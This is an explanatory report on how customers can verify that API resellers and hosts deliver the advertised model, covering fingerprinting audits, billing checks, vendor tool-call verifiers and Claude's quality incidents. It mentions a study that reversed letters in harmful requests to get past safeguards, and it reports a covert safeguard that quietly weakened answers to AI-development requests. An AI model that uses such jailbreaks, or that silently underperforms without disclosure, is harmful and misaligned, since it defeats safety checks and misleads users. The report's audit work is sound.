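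When service H was asked for GPT-4o-mini, its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B separately and compared it with the real GPT-4o-mini. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% and GPT-4o-mini 44.61%, so a customer who used only that test would have noticed almost no difference. The gap was much larger on AIME, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%, but AIME has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of about three problems per run.

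The GPT-5 results from services A and E are harder to explain. LLMmap matched the model to GLM-4-9B, but both services' AIME scores were only 2 to 8 points below the official one, a much smaller gap than the researchers would expect from a model of that size. LLMmap returns the nearest match from a list of 60 models, so a hidden prompt might have made real GPT-5 answers look most like GLM's. The services could also have mixed the two models.

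Customers therefore need separate tests of identity and quality. The retailer could use a fingerprint test to check identity, and a few hundred past refund cases for which it knows the right decision to check quality.

Researchers who use shadow APIs can also draw the wrong conclusions about safety. In one test, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues sent harmful requests with the letters reversed to get past a model's safeguards. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the three services scored about 0.67, so a paper based on any of them would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

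### Ten commercial gateways

Lin and colleagues developed GateScope, which tests gateways on the content of their answers, memory in long conversations, billing and response time. It identifies a model by sending it 55 questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography. Each answer must list the reasoning steps and then give a final answer in a fixed format. GateScope records features such as the number of steps, their length and whether the final answer is correct. It has a classifier for each of 24 models, trained to recognise that model's answers from these features.

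On official APIs, the classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.968, where 1 would mean that they recognised every answer from their own model and never mistook another model's answer for it. The researchers also tested GateScope on five models that were not among the 24, and it did not mistake any of them for a known model.

They then tested ten commercial gateways, nine of which offered GPT-5. The table shows the share of answers that GateScope matched to the advertised model at four of the gateways. These four are numbered from best to worst on GPT-5.

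| | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | 97% | 90% | 91% |
| Gateway 1 | 97% | 92% | 92% |
| Gateway 2 | 48% | 42% | 85% |
| Gateway 3 | 35% | 81% | 80% |
| Gateway 4 | 13% | 38% | 55% |

The 13% at Gateway 4 does not mean that the gateway substituted another model for 87% of requests. GateScope fails to match some genuine answers, including 10% of those from GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's own API. A hidden prompt could make genuine answers harder to recognise, and some of a substitute's answers may match by chance.

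Suppose that genuine answers delivered through a gateway match at rate h, a substitute's answers match at rate r, and the gateway substitutes a share s of requests. The overall match rate is then

m = (1 − s)h + sr

and the substituted share is

s = (h − m) / (h − r)

At another of the gateways, 71% of GPT-5 answers matched. The same figure is compatible with very different amounts of substitution.

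| Assumption | h | r | Substituted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers match as often as on the official API, and the substitute's never match | 97% | 0% | 27% |
| Genuine answers match as often as on the official API, and 30% of the substitute's match | 97% | 30% | 39% |
| A hidden prompt makes genuine answers harder to recognise, and the substitute's never match | 75% | 0% | 5% |

An auditor therefore needs to know how the substitute model answers. IRIS, the random-string test from Zhang and colleagues, can estimate the share of answers that come from a substitute only if its reference data already includes that model.

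Comparing several models at one gateway gives a better idea of the cause. Gateway 4 had low match rates for every model, even GPT-5-nano. A seller saves little by replacing such a cheap model, so something that affects all traffic, such as an added prompt, probably explains part of the drop. Gateway 2's match rates were within about ten points of the official rate for most models but below 50% for four. Substitution is more likely there, although one of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is also cheap.

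GateScope tests memory with a 25-turn conversation. Model APIs generally do not remember earlier messages, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation with each request. A gateway can save money by dropping part of the conversation. In the first turn, GateScope gives the model the role of a toy expert whose favourite toy is LEGO. It then moves to another subject, checks the model's memory at turn 10, and changes the favourite toy to Transformers at turn 11. After 12 more turns on other subjects, it asks the model for its profession and favourite toy.

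Over five conversations, GPT-4o passed all 15 memory checks on OpenAI's API but only six through Gateway 2. The gateway may have dropped earlier messages or used a weaker model. GPT-4o-mini failed seven of the 15 checks even on OpenAI's API, so the test is useful only for models that pass it on their developer's own API.

The response times that Lin and colleagues published need an explanation. For mathematics questions to GPT-4o, the shortest, median and longest times at Gateway 4 are all 2.24 times the official API's. The other gateways' times follow the same pattern with different multipliers. Separate measurements would not produce such exact ratios. The researchers have released their code, so others can repeat the study, which would be worth doing before relying on its exact percentages.

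### Checking the bill

GateScope calculates what each conversation should cost:

expected cost = (input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Cached tokens are input tokens that the provider has recently processed and can reuse, and it usually charges less for them. The 25-turn GPT-4o test used 139,025 input tokens on OpenAI's API, including 67,705 cached ones, and 201,060 output tokens. OpenAI's prices per million tokens were $2.50 for uncached input, $1.25 for cached input and $10 for output. The expected cost was $0.18 + $0.08 + $2.01 = $2.27, which is what OpenAI charged.

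One gateway reported 140,987 input tokens, none of them cached, and 213,446 output tokens. At its published prices this should have cost 6.81, but it charged 11.09, which is 62.8% too much. Lin and colleagues do not state the currency. Another gateway charged 7.6% too much for GPT-4o, and the other eight charged the expected amount.

A correct total can still hide problems because the formula uses the gateway's own token counts. Gateway 3 charged the expected amount but reported 365,097 output tokens, 82% more than OpenAI did. The model may have written longer answers, or the gateway may have inflated the count. A total also counts as correct if the gateway gives no cache discount, and seven of the ten gateways gave none for GPT-4o. Losing the discount would have added only about eight cents to the OpenAI bill, but it matters much more for a coding agent that sends a long history with each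 request.

A customer can check a reseller's token counts by sending identical requests to the reseller and the official API. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *What the Middleman Delivers* with 20 resale services that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Five of the services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. The researchers could see account balances at six services, and all six charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported, including the unexplained extra tokens at one service.

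If the retailer made 10,000 requests a day at $2.50 per million input tokens, an extra 4,200 tokens per request would cost it $105 a day, and an extra 60,000 would cost it $1,500 a day.

### How resellers get cheap access

A seller with very low prices may still be using the real model, because it may have paid almost nothing for access. In July 2026, Okta, which sells login systems, investigated a service called Poison Claude. Amazon was offering new cloud customers $100 in credits that they could spend on models in Bedrock. Poison Claude said it pooled accounts with bonus credits and sent each request through one of them. It charged 5 to 15% of the official price and had 872 active users, according to a status page that it had accidentally left public.

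A second service, Ecomagent, said it used credits meant for startups. An example response on its website had an ID in the format used by Google's Vertex AI, but the responses Okta received in a test did not. A response ID may give a clue to the upstream route, but a reseller can change its supplier or rewrite the ID.

Resellers have several other sources of cheap access:

- They divide a flat-rate subscription among many customers. Qian describes resellers doing this with Anthropic's $200 plan, which allows far more usage than $200 would buy at per-token prices.
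- They buy credits that startups have not used. Lenhard (2026), in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, reproduces an offer of access to OpenAI and Claude models at 40 to 50% below list price.
- They use stolen payment cards or customers' stolen keys.
- They buy at a wholesale discount from authorised distributors, according to 华尔街见闻's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article on the Chinese resale trade.

A company that sells API access may not know where that access comes from. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a chain in which merchants create accounts in bulk, pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of them behind one API, and resellers sell access to the pool. Service E in the CISPA audit had more than 54 upstream suppliers and labelled some of its endpoints as reverse-engineered, distilled or unstable. The researchers tested only the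 endpoints that Service E labelled as official.

Pooling could explain some of the faults that auditors found. Lenhard reports that some pools get access through consumer coding apps instead of a model maker's API. Such an app may add its own long instructions to each request, which would increase the token count and change the answers. Access through these apps might also explain why four of the services that Wu and colleagues tested returned tool calls when the request had turned tools off. When a pool moves customers between accounts, they also lose cached text and pay full price to process it again.

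Price is a weak guide to quality. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, but 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. Service E charged about 28% less than OpenAI for GPT models and had the fewest fingerprint mismatches of the three services. Wu and colleagues tested services with questions that the official models answer correctly and cheaper models often get wrong. They flagged seven of ten low-priced services and two of ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

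The results can also change quickly. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of service and model had gained or lost a flag. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend running a few identity tests every day or every few thousand requests.

Resellers may also profit from their customers' data. Qian reports that several Chinese developers say resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from records of the customers' prompts and answers. Nobody has established how common this is, but any reseller that decrypts requests can keep a copy of them.

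### What to check before signing

The definition of a shadow API gives a buyer three things to check before signing a contract.

| Check | What to ask for | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | A company name and registration number that appear in an official register, with terms of service | The buyer knows whom to hold to the contract |
| Upstream route | The name of the host behind each model, and a setting that limits requests to chosen hosts | The buyer can ask the host whether it supplies this gateway |
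| Credentials | The option to use the buyer's own account with the model maker or host | The buyer can see its usage and charges at the source |

Registration alone is weak evidence that a service provides the model it claims. Of the 17 services, only Service H had a verified Chinese website registration, but four of its eight models failed the fingerprint test. Service E, run by an individual with no verifiable registration, had two failures.

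The retailer gets the best evidence if the gateway calls Claude with the retailer's own Anthropic key, because the usage then appears in the retailer's Anthropic account. The retailer can compare that record with the gateway's log, and any requests the gateway answered with another model would be missing from Anthropic's record. An intruder could steal the key from the gateway, so the retailer should create a separate key for this purpose and set a spending limit on it. A reseller whose discount comes from pooled accounts cannot offer this arrangement at the same price.

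A buyer who still chooses a reseller should keep the prepaid balance small. The 华尔街见闻 article reports that some operators have disappeared with their customers' money.

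## Moonshot's tests of companies that host its Kimi models

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so any company with enough hardware can host them. On 5 October 2026, ModelIndex's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers of Kimi K3. They compete on price and speed, but the same model can give worse results at one host than at another.

After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, many users complained about its tool calls, and Moonshot found large differences between hosts. These differences would matter to the retailer because its refund software cannot look up an order if the tool call leaves out the order number.

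Serving software can cause such differences even if the weights are correct. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared the same models on several serving programs. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored ten percentage points lower with Ollama than with the reference software.

### Two measurements of tool calls

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's official API. Each request contains a conversation and a list of functions that the model may call. The test makes two measurements:

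- Trigger similarity measures how closely the host matches the official API in whether it calls a tool.
- Schema accuracy is the share of the host's tool calls that have a valid format. A schema lists the inputs a function needs and their types, such as an order number written as text.

Neither measurement tests whether the model chose the right function, so a host's model could call the wrong one in a valid format and still get a perfect score.

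Trigger similarity is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the host's calls that the official API also made) and recall (the share of the official API's calls that the host also made). If the host makes H calls, the official API makes O, and they agree on A of them, then

F1 = 2A / (H + O)

In Moonshot's November 2025 test, the host Groq made 1,042 calls and the official API made 1,274. Moonshot published a score of 69.52% for Groq, which means that Groq and the official API agreed on about 805 calls (2 × 805 / (1,042 + 1,274) = 69.5%). Groq therefore made about 237 calls that the official API did not, and missed about 469 that the official API made.

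Because of random sampling, even the official API's results vary between runs. Moonshot ran it several times on K2-0905, the September 2025 version of K2, and got an average similarity of 84% and a minimum of 82.71%, so it set the pass mark at 80%. If two official runs each made 1,274 calls, a score of 84% would mean that they agreed on about 1,070 and each made about 204 calls that the other did not.

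The table shows some of the K2-0905 results from 15 November 2025. Hosts may have changed their software since then, so the results are no guide to which host to choose now. Moonshot gave exact similarity scores only for hosts that failed.

| Host or software | Tool calls | Trigger similarity | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | 1,274 | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | At least 80% | 100% |
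| Groq | 1,042 | 69.52% | 100% |
| vLLM (open-source serving software) | 1,325 | At least 80% | 76.00% |
| SGLang (open-source serving software) | 1,269 | At least 80% | 73.13% |
| Together | 1,266 | At least 80% | 71.96% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Groq could produce perfectly formatted tool calls and still fail on similarity because the two results depend on different parts of the system. Serving software can enforce a valid format through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema. But whether the model calls a tool depends on the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings. Groq's results suggest that it enforced formats well but differed from the official API in one of these other respects.

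Four hosts, including Together, had schema accuracy of 72 to 73%, close to the results for SGLang and vLLM. These hosts may have been running one of the two programs without adding their own format enforcement. Nebius called tools only about half as often as the official API, a more basic problem that would have limited its similarity to 67% even if all 644 of its calls had matched.

The results for K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, show that a host can score only a few points below the pass mark while behaving very differently from the official API. The official API averaged 76% similarity against itself, and the pass mark was 73%. The host Chutes scored 68.10%, but it called a tool in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for the official API. A host that called a tool every time would have scored about 66%, roughly two points below Chutes.

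### How vLLM went from 218 valid calls to 1,007

A developer who ran Moonshot's test on vLLM got only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official API. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the failures to three incompatibilities between vLLM and the model's files.

1. A missing prompt marker. Kimi's chat template should end the prompt with a marker that tells the model to start its reply. The template added the marker only if vLLM passed it a particular setting. Kimi's code accepted this setting but did not declare it by name, and vLLM discards undeclared settings for security reasons. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text.
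2. An empty field turned into a list. When an earlier message contained only a tool call, its text field was empty. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template copied the list's code into the prompt.
3. A strict identifier parser. Kimi labels each tool call in a form such as "functions.search:2". If the conversation contained labels in another format, the model sometimes wrote just "search:2". vLLM's parser expected a full stop in the label, so it failed and threw away the call.

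The developer found the first fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it as plain text, which removed most of the failures. Moonshot then corrected the template to fix the first two faults. For the third, it recommended that hosts rename old labels before sending a conversation to the model, as Moonshot's own API already did.

After the fixes, vLLM made 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 (76%) were valid. Its trigger similarity was 83.57%, almost the same as the official API's average when compared with itself. Some of the 318 remaining errors were calls to functions that had appeared earlier in the conversation but that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding. vLLM had no equivalent.

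The cause was incompatible software, not fraud. A host could have downloaded the correct weights, served them with popular software and still lost more than 80% of the valid tool calls. The official API also renamed labels and used the Enforcer, two safeguards that did not come with the weights. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* likewise warns that quality can drop when a model's public chat template differs from the one its maker uses.

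### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, together with the Kimi K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks.

| Check | Task | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Short requests with correct and incorrect settings | A host that accepts settings it should reject |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, for about five minutes | Broken image handling |
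| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with long answers | Faults in stored calculations, and quantization damage that short tests miss |
| Tool calls | The K2 Vendor Verifier test | Wrong decisions to call a tool, and invalid formats |
| SWE-Bench | Fixing faults in real software | Failures that build up over a long coding task |

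The parameter check comes first because Moonshot had traced many reports of poor scores to incorrect sampling settings. Its API now requires a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, part of the open-source testing toolkit EvalScope, sends 11 short requests for each configuration. The host must accept the request with no settings and the five with default values, and reject the five with wrong values. A host that accepts all 11 fails because its customers could get worse answers without any warning.

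The mathematics check tries each of its 30 problems 32 times, which makes it more precise than a single run. The official API got 98.4% of the 960 answers right. The standard error at that score is about 0.4 percentage points, so a host's score of 96% would be unlikely to be due to chance.

The whole test took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each, or about 240 chip-hours. A host can reasonably run it before launching a model, but it takes a lot of computing for a daily check. Outsiders cannot repeat all of it, because Moonshot did not release the SWE-Bench part.

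Moonshot said it would give hosts early access to new models, help fix the main serving programs and maintain a public leaderboard of hosts. It does not appear to have published the leaderboard, and no comparable set of host results seems to be available for Kimi K3.

*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the serving software vLLM, reports that K3 scored 88.9% on OCRBench and 81.8% on the image version of MMMU Pro, but gives no official scores for comparison. K3 builds its prompts with a Python program instead of a template, so vLLM had to reproduce that program. vLLM warns that K3 occasionally writes a tool call in a format that vLLM's parser does not handle, and the customer's software then receives an empty result. It advises customers to check every call against their schema and retry if the result is empty.

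Several hosts on ModelIndex's list label their version of K3 "fp4", meaning four-bit precision. Moonshot released K3 with four-bit weights, so the label alone does not suggest a degraded copy.

### Tests by other model makers

OpenAI published a test for hosts of its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, six days after releasing the larger model. Kundel (2025) explains in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* that a host should produce no invalid requests and score over 90% on two measures, the share of tasks that succeed in at least one of several attempts and the share that succeed in every attempt. Kundel calls this a smoke test, a quick check for major faults, and recommends following it with mathematics, science and health benchmarks. OpenAI leaves hosts and customers to run these tests themselves.

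MiniMax, another Chinese model maker, adopted Moonshot's trigger similarity measure and added checks for particular faults. One check detects hosts that put a function's inputs in alphabetical order, which can confuse the model. In another, MiniMax asks questions in languages such as Japanese and fails any answer that contains Russian letters. This can reveal a wrong setting for top-k, which limits the choice of each token to the k most likely. On vLLM, MiniMax-M2.1 passed 90% of the language checks with the top-k setting and 60% without it.

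In January 2026, MiniMax found that one host, GMICloud, had a trigger similarity of 81.37%, while every other host it tested scored above 97%. EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* test set has only 102 requests, though MiniMax runs each request in its own set ten times. In April 2026, MiniMax's own service had a schema accuracy of 95.59% for its M2.5 model, below the 98% that MiniMax expects of other hosts.

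### OpenRouter's ranking of hosts

A gateway can compare hosts using real traffic. In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenRouter began checking every tool call that passed through it. It checked whether the call was valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data), named a function the customer had offered, and matched the schema. In October it launched a hand-picked list of reliable hosts for five models.

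In March 2026, OpenRouter replaced the list with an automatic ranking for requests that include tools. The ranking moves unusually slow or unreliable hosts to the back of the queue. Oliva (2026) reports in *Auto Exacto* that the share of requests with tool-call errors fell by 88% for GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7, from about 8% to about 1%. For gpt-oss-120b it fell from 5.6% to 3.5%. These figures compare periods before and after the change, over two days at most, so differences in traffic could explain some of the improvement.

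Oliva blames most tool-call problems on the parsers in serving software and says OpenRouter has seen no measurable effect from quantization alone. The vLLM case and MiniMax's February 2026 results both fit this explanation. In MiniMax's results, one host had a trigger similarity of 99.05% at 16 bits and another had 99.28% at 8 bits. Quantization could still harm other abilities, which is why Moonshot tests long mathematical answers.

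According to its current documentation, *Auto Exacto*, OpenRouter also runs two benchmarks on each host: GPQA and a simulated airline help desk where the model has to use tools. It sets a baseline for each model from the median host score over about the first 21 days of testing. It moves a host down if the host's score falls more than two standard deviations below this baseline.

This method has a weakness if testing starts when a model is released. Oliva says hosts differ most at that time because their software still needs fixes. If most hosts had the same fault in the first three weeks, the baseline would be too low, and none of them would look unusual in the ranking. Moonshot's comparison with the official API would detect such a fault.

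### Could a host recognise the test?

Half of Moonshot's 4,000 tool-call requests are public, so a dishonest host could give them special treatment, as it could with known fingerprint prompts. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ventor-QTest* that "a finite suite can be recognized". Keeping the other half private only delays the problem, because a host can store the requests it receives and recognize them next time. Moonshot tested many hosts through OpenRouter, which may hide who is sending the requests, but a host could still recognize the requests themselves.

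The objection is weaker for the faults Moonshot mainly found, because a host with a broken template has no reason to hide it and a public test helps the host fix it. Clark says OpenRouter does not believe any of its hosts has ever intentionally reduced quality, though OpenRouter has a commercial interest in its hosts' reputation. OpenRouter's error rates are also harder to manipulate than a fixed test because they come from customers' ordinary requests. But a cheaper model that makes valid tool calls would not raise those error rates, so detecting deliberate substitution still requires statistical tests of the model's answers.

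Wu, Ying and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tried such a test on DeepSeek models. They sent each host 12 prompts 50 times and compared the answers with the probabilities from DeepSeek's official API. All six outside services differed significantly from the official API, which passed when tested against itself. Like other statistical tests, this one could not show the cause of a difference, and it did not cover tool calls, so it complements Moonshot's test but does not replace it.

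### A model maker judging its competitors

Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it gains customers if other hosts look unreliable. Its announcement of the K2 Thinking results, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), also promotes the official API as giving "a major performance boost" for tool calls. Moonshot chose the test requests and the pass marks, and it compares other hosts with its own service.

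Moonshot's tests have some protections against bias. Moonshot has published its code and half of the tool-call requests, so a host can repeat the test to dispute a result. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* packages 2,000 requests with the official API's decisions, so a customer can run the comparison without relying on Moonshot's tables. Five competing hosts made no format errors in the K2-0905 results. Moonshot also helped fix vLLM, which its competitors use.

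Independent testers can also make this comparison, but they usually need the same reference. *Token Arena* (2026) compares each endpoint's token probabilities with those from the model maker's API on 1,024 prompts. It does not penalise the difference if a host openly labels its version as quantized.

A comparison with the official API measures similarity, which is not always the same as quality. A host could lose marks for making better decisions about when to call a tool, or gain them by copying a fault in Moonshot's service. The comparison also depends on the official API continuing to offer the model. TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models by the end of December* reports that Moonshot plans to withdraw its K2 models from the API by the end of 2026. Testers will still have the saved responses after that, but they cannot collect new ones from the official service.

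## Claude's quality incidents and other changes made by the provider

Moonshot's tests use the model maker's own API as the standard for other hosts, but a model maker's service can have faults too. In August and September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic later published an unusually detailed account of them.

### The faults of August and September 2025

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which it had configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong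 type of server.

Some customers were affected much more than the averages suggest because Anthropic's routing is sticky, so follow-up requests tend to go to the server that handled the first one. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 conversations of 20 messages each, and 0.8% of the 20,000 messages go to the wrong server. If each message were routed independently, the 160 affected messages would be spread over about 148 conversations. With completely sticky routing, they would make up eight entire conversations, and the other 992 would be unaffected.

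The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August, these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change to the setting on 2 September.

The third fault could remove the most likely token from consideration. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the program could then give the highest score to different tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed tokens disappearing and added a workaround. In August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause.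 This exposed a deeper fault, in which a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

In the refund example at temperature 1, the retailer's system looks up the order in 64% of runs. If that option were removed, it would escalate the case in 56% of runs, ask for clarification in 39% and deny the request in 5%. The real fault depended on the batch size and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault only for Claude Haiku 3.5, but also reversed the change for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

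Customers who reached Claude through other clouds had far fewer problems.

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | 0.18% at the peak | Under 0.0004% |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | None | None |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | None | None |

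Anthropic told customers in its 2025 documentation that models with the same snapshot date were identical on all platforms. The weights may well have been identical, but the servers and routing differed. A customer who sent the same prompts to Bedrock and to Anthropic's API would therefore have been more likely to notice the faults than one who monitored only the API.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

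Anthropic was already running benchmarks and releasing changes to small groups of users first. A calculation shows why a benchmark can miss a fault as rare as the first one. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. If 0.8% of requests fail outright, the score falls by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 percentage points. The standard error of the score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

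Chance alone therefore often moves the score by more than the fault does. The test would need about 15,600 questions before the drop equalled two standard errors. If 16% of requests failed, the score would fall by 12.8 points. The same test would easily detect that drop, but only if it ran at the right time and its requests took the same route as customers'. The real effect on scores was probably smaller, since a misrouted request could still get a good answer. Anthropic also found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

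Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not reported. The complaints were confusing, since each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms.

On 9 September, 35 days after the first fault began, Anthropic told customers on its status page that two faults had affected some requests (*Model output quality*, 2025). It said the first had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests until 4 September. The full account, published by 17 September, gave the 16% figure. It also reported that Anthropic had not finished installing the fix on its own platforms and Vertex AI until 16 September, and that Bedrock did not yet have it.

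Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy, and added a test for unexpected characters.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026, users began complaining that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

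| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, but users found the tool less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its choices |
| Telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

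The problems lasted 47 days in all. They did not affect the API, so the retailer's refund software would have avoided them if it called the API directly. If the retailer had built it with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents, the software could have had the same problems as Claude Code.

Some users collected their own evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the head of a security company said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. Anthropic's figure of 3% is far lower, but it measures something different and covers only one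 of the three changes.

Nolan also describes customers who cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Many suspected that the company was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. But it chose the lower reasoning effort knowing from its own tests that this slightly reduced intelligence, and it told users about the change in the product. Whether that degraded the service depends on whether the customer considers the product to be the model alone or the model with its usual settings.

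The remedies from 2025 may have helped with part of the problem. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and the systems that run the models were unaffected, which continuous tests on those systems should make possible. But the new faults were in the software around the model. Anthropic's usual evaluations found no harm from the word limits in several weeks of testing, and a broader set detected the harm only during the investigation. The memory bug passed human and automated code reviews and took over a week to trace. Anthropic published its full explanation 50 days after the first change, compared with 43 days in 2025.

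Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. InfoQ mentions two complaints that these steps may not resolve. One user reported that the word limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. Others found that Claude Code hands tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only detailed logs show this.

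### Fixed names, moving names and retirement

A customer who wants to use the same model next month needs a model name that always refers to the same weights. Customers can't reliably tell from the form of a name whether it does.

| Name in the request | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 | One fixed snapshot |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | An alias for the newest snapshot of Haiku 4.5 |
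| claude-sonnet-4-6 | One fixed snapshot, although the name has no date |
| chat-latest | The latest model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI changed five times between 28 May and 24 November 2026 |

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation, and that many customers wrongly assume the new names are aliases. Anthropic does not change the weights behind these names, but it can change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling software, and such changes occasionally alter the model's behaviour. The three faults of 2025 all came from changes of this kind.

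OpenAI makes similar changes. In February 2026, it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Customers who did not read the changelog would have seen quality change under the same model name.

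Every fixed model name eventually stops working because providers retire their models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. On 30 September 2026 it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests for that model on its API have returned an error since 30 November. Claude models on Bedrock and on Google's managed service have their own retirement dates. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. In its list of retirements, OpenAI gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, until 14 January 2027, without explaining the shorter period.

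Customers can partly automate checking for models that are about to be shut down. OpenAI includes shutdown dates in the list of models that software can retrieve. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by API key and model, which helps them find forgotten programs that still call an old model.

Providers also retire settings and tools that customers' tests depend on. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects temperature, top-p and top-k settings for every model, so a scheduled test that sets the temperature to 0 will fail after an upgrade. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move their evaluations to another tool.

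### Safeguards that switch models

Some providers deliberately answer certain requests with a different model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that openly passed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to a less capable model. For requests about developing advanced AI models, however, Fable 5 would give a weakened answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

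Researchers and developers objected, and Anthropic apologised the next day and made the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's reason for hiding it, which was that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses. Anthropic said a visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust and takes longer to build, while a hidden one can be narrower and affect fewer innocent requests.

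For those two days, the endpoint behaved as documented, but a customer could not have told from a response that Anthropic had weakened it. Ordinary monitoring would not have helped either, because the retailer could run its refund tests every hour without triggering a safeguard aimed at people who build AI models.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how the API now handles requests stopped by a safety classifier. The response gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". The API tries another model only if the customer has asked for this in the request, either by accepting Anthropic's recommended fallback or by naming up to three models.

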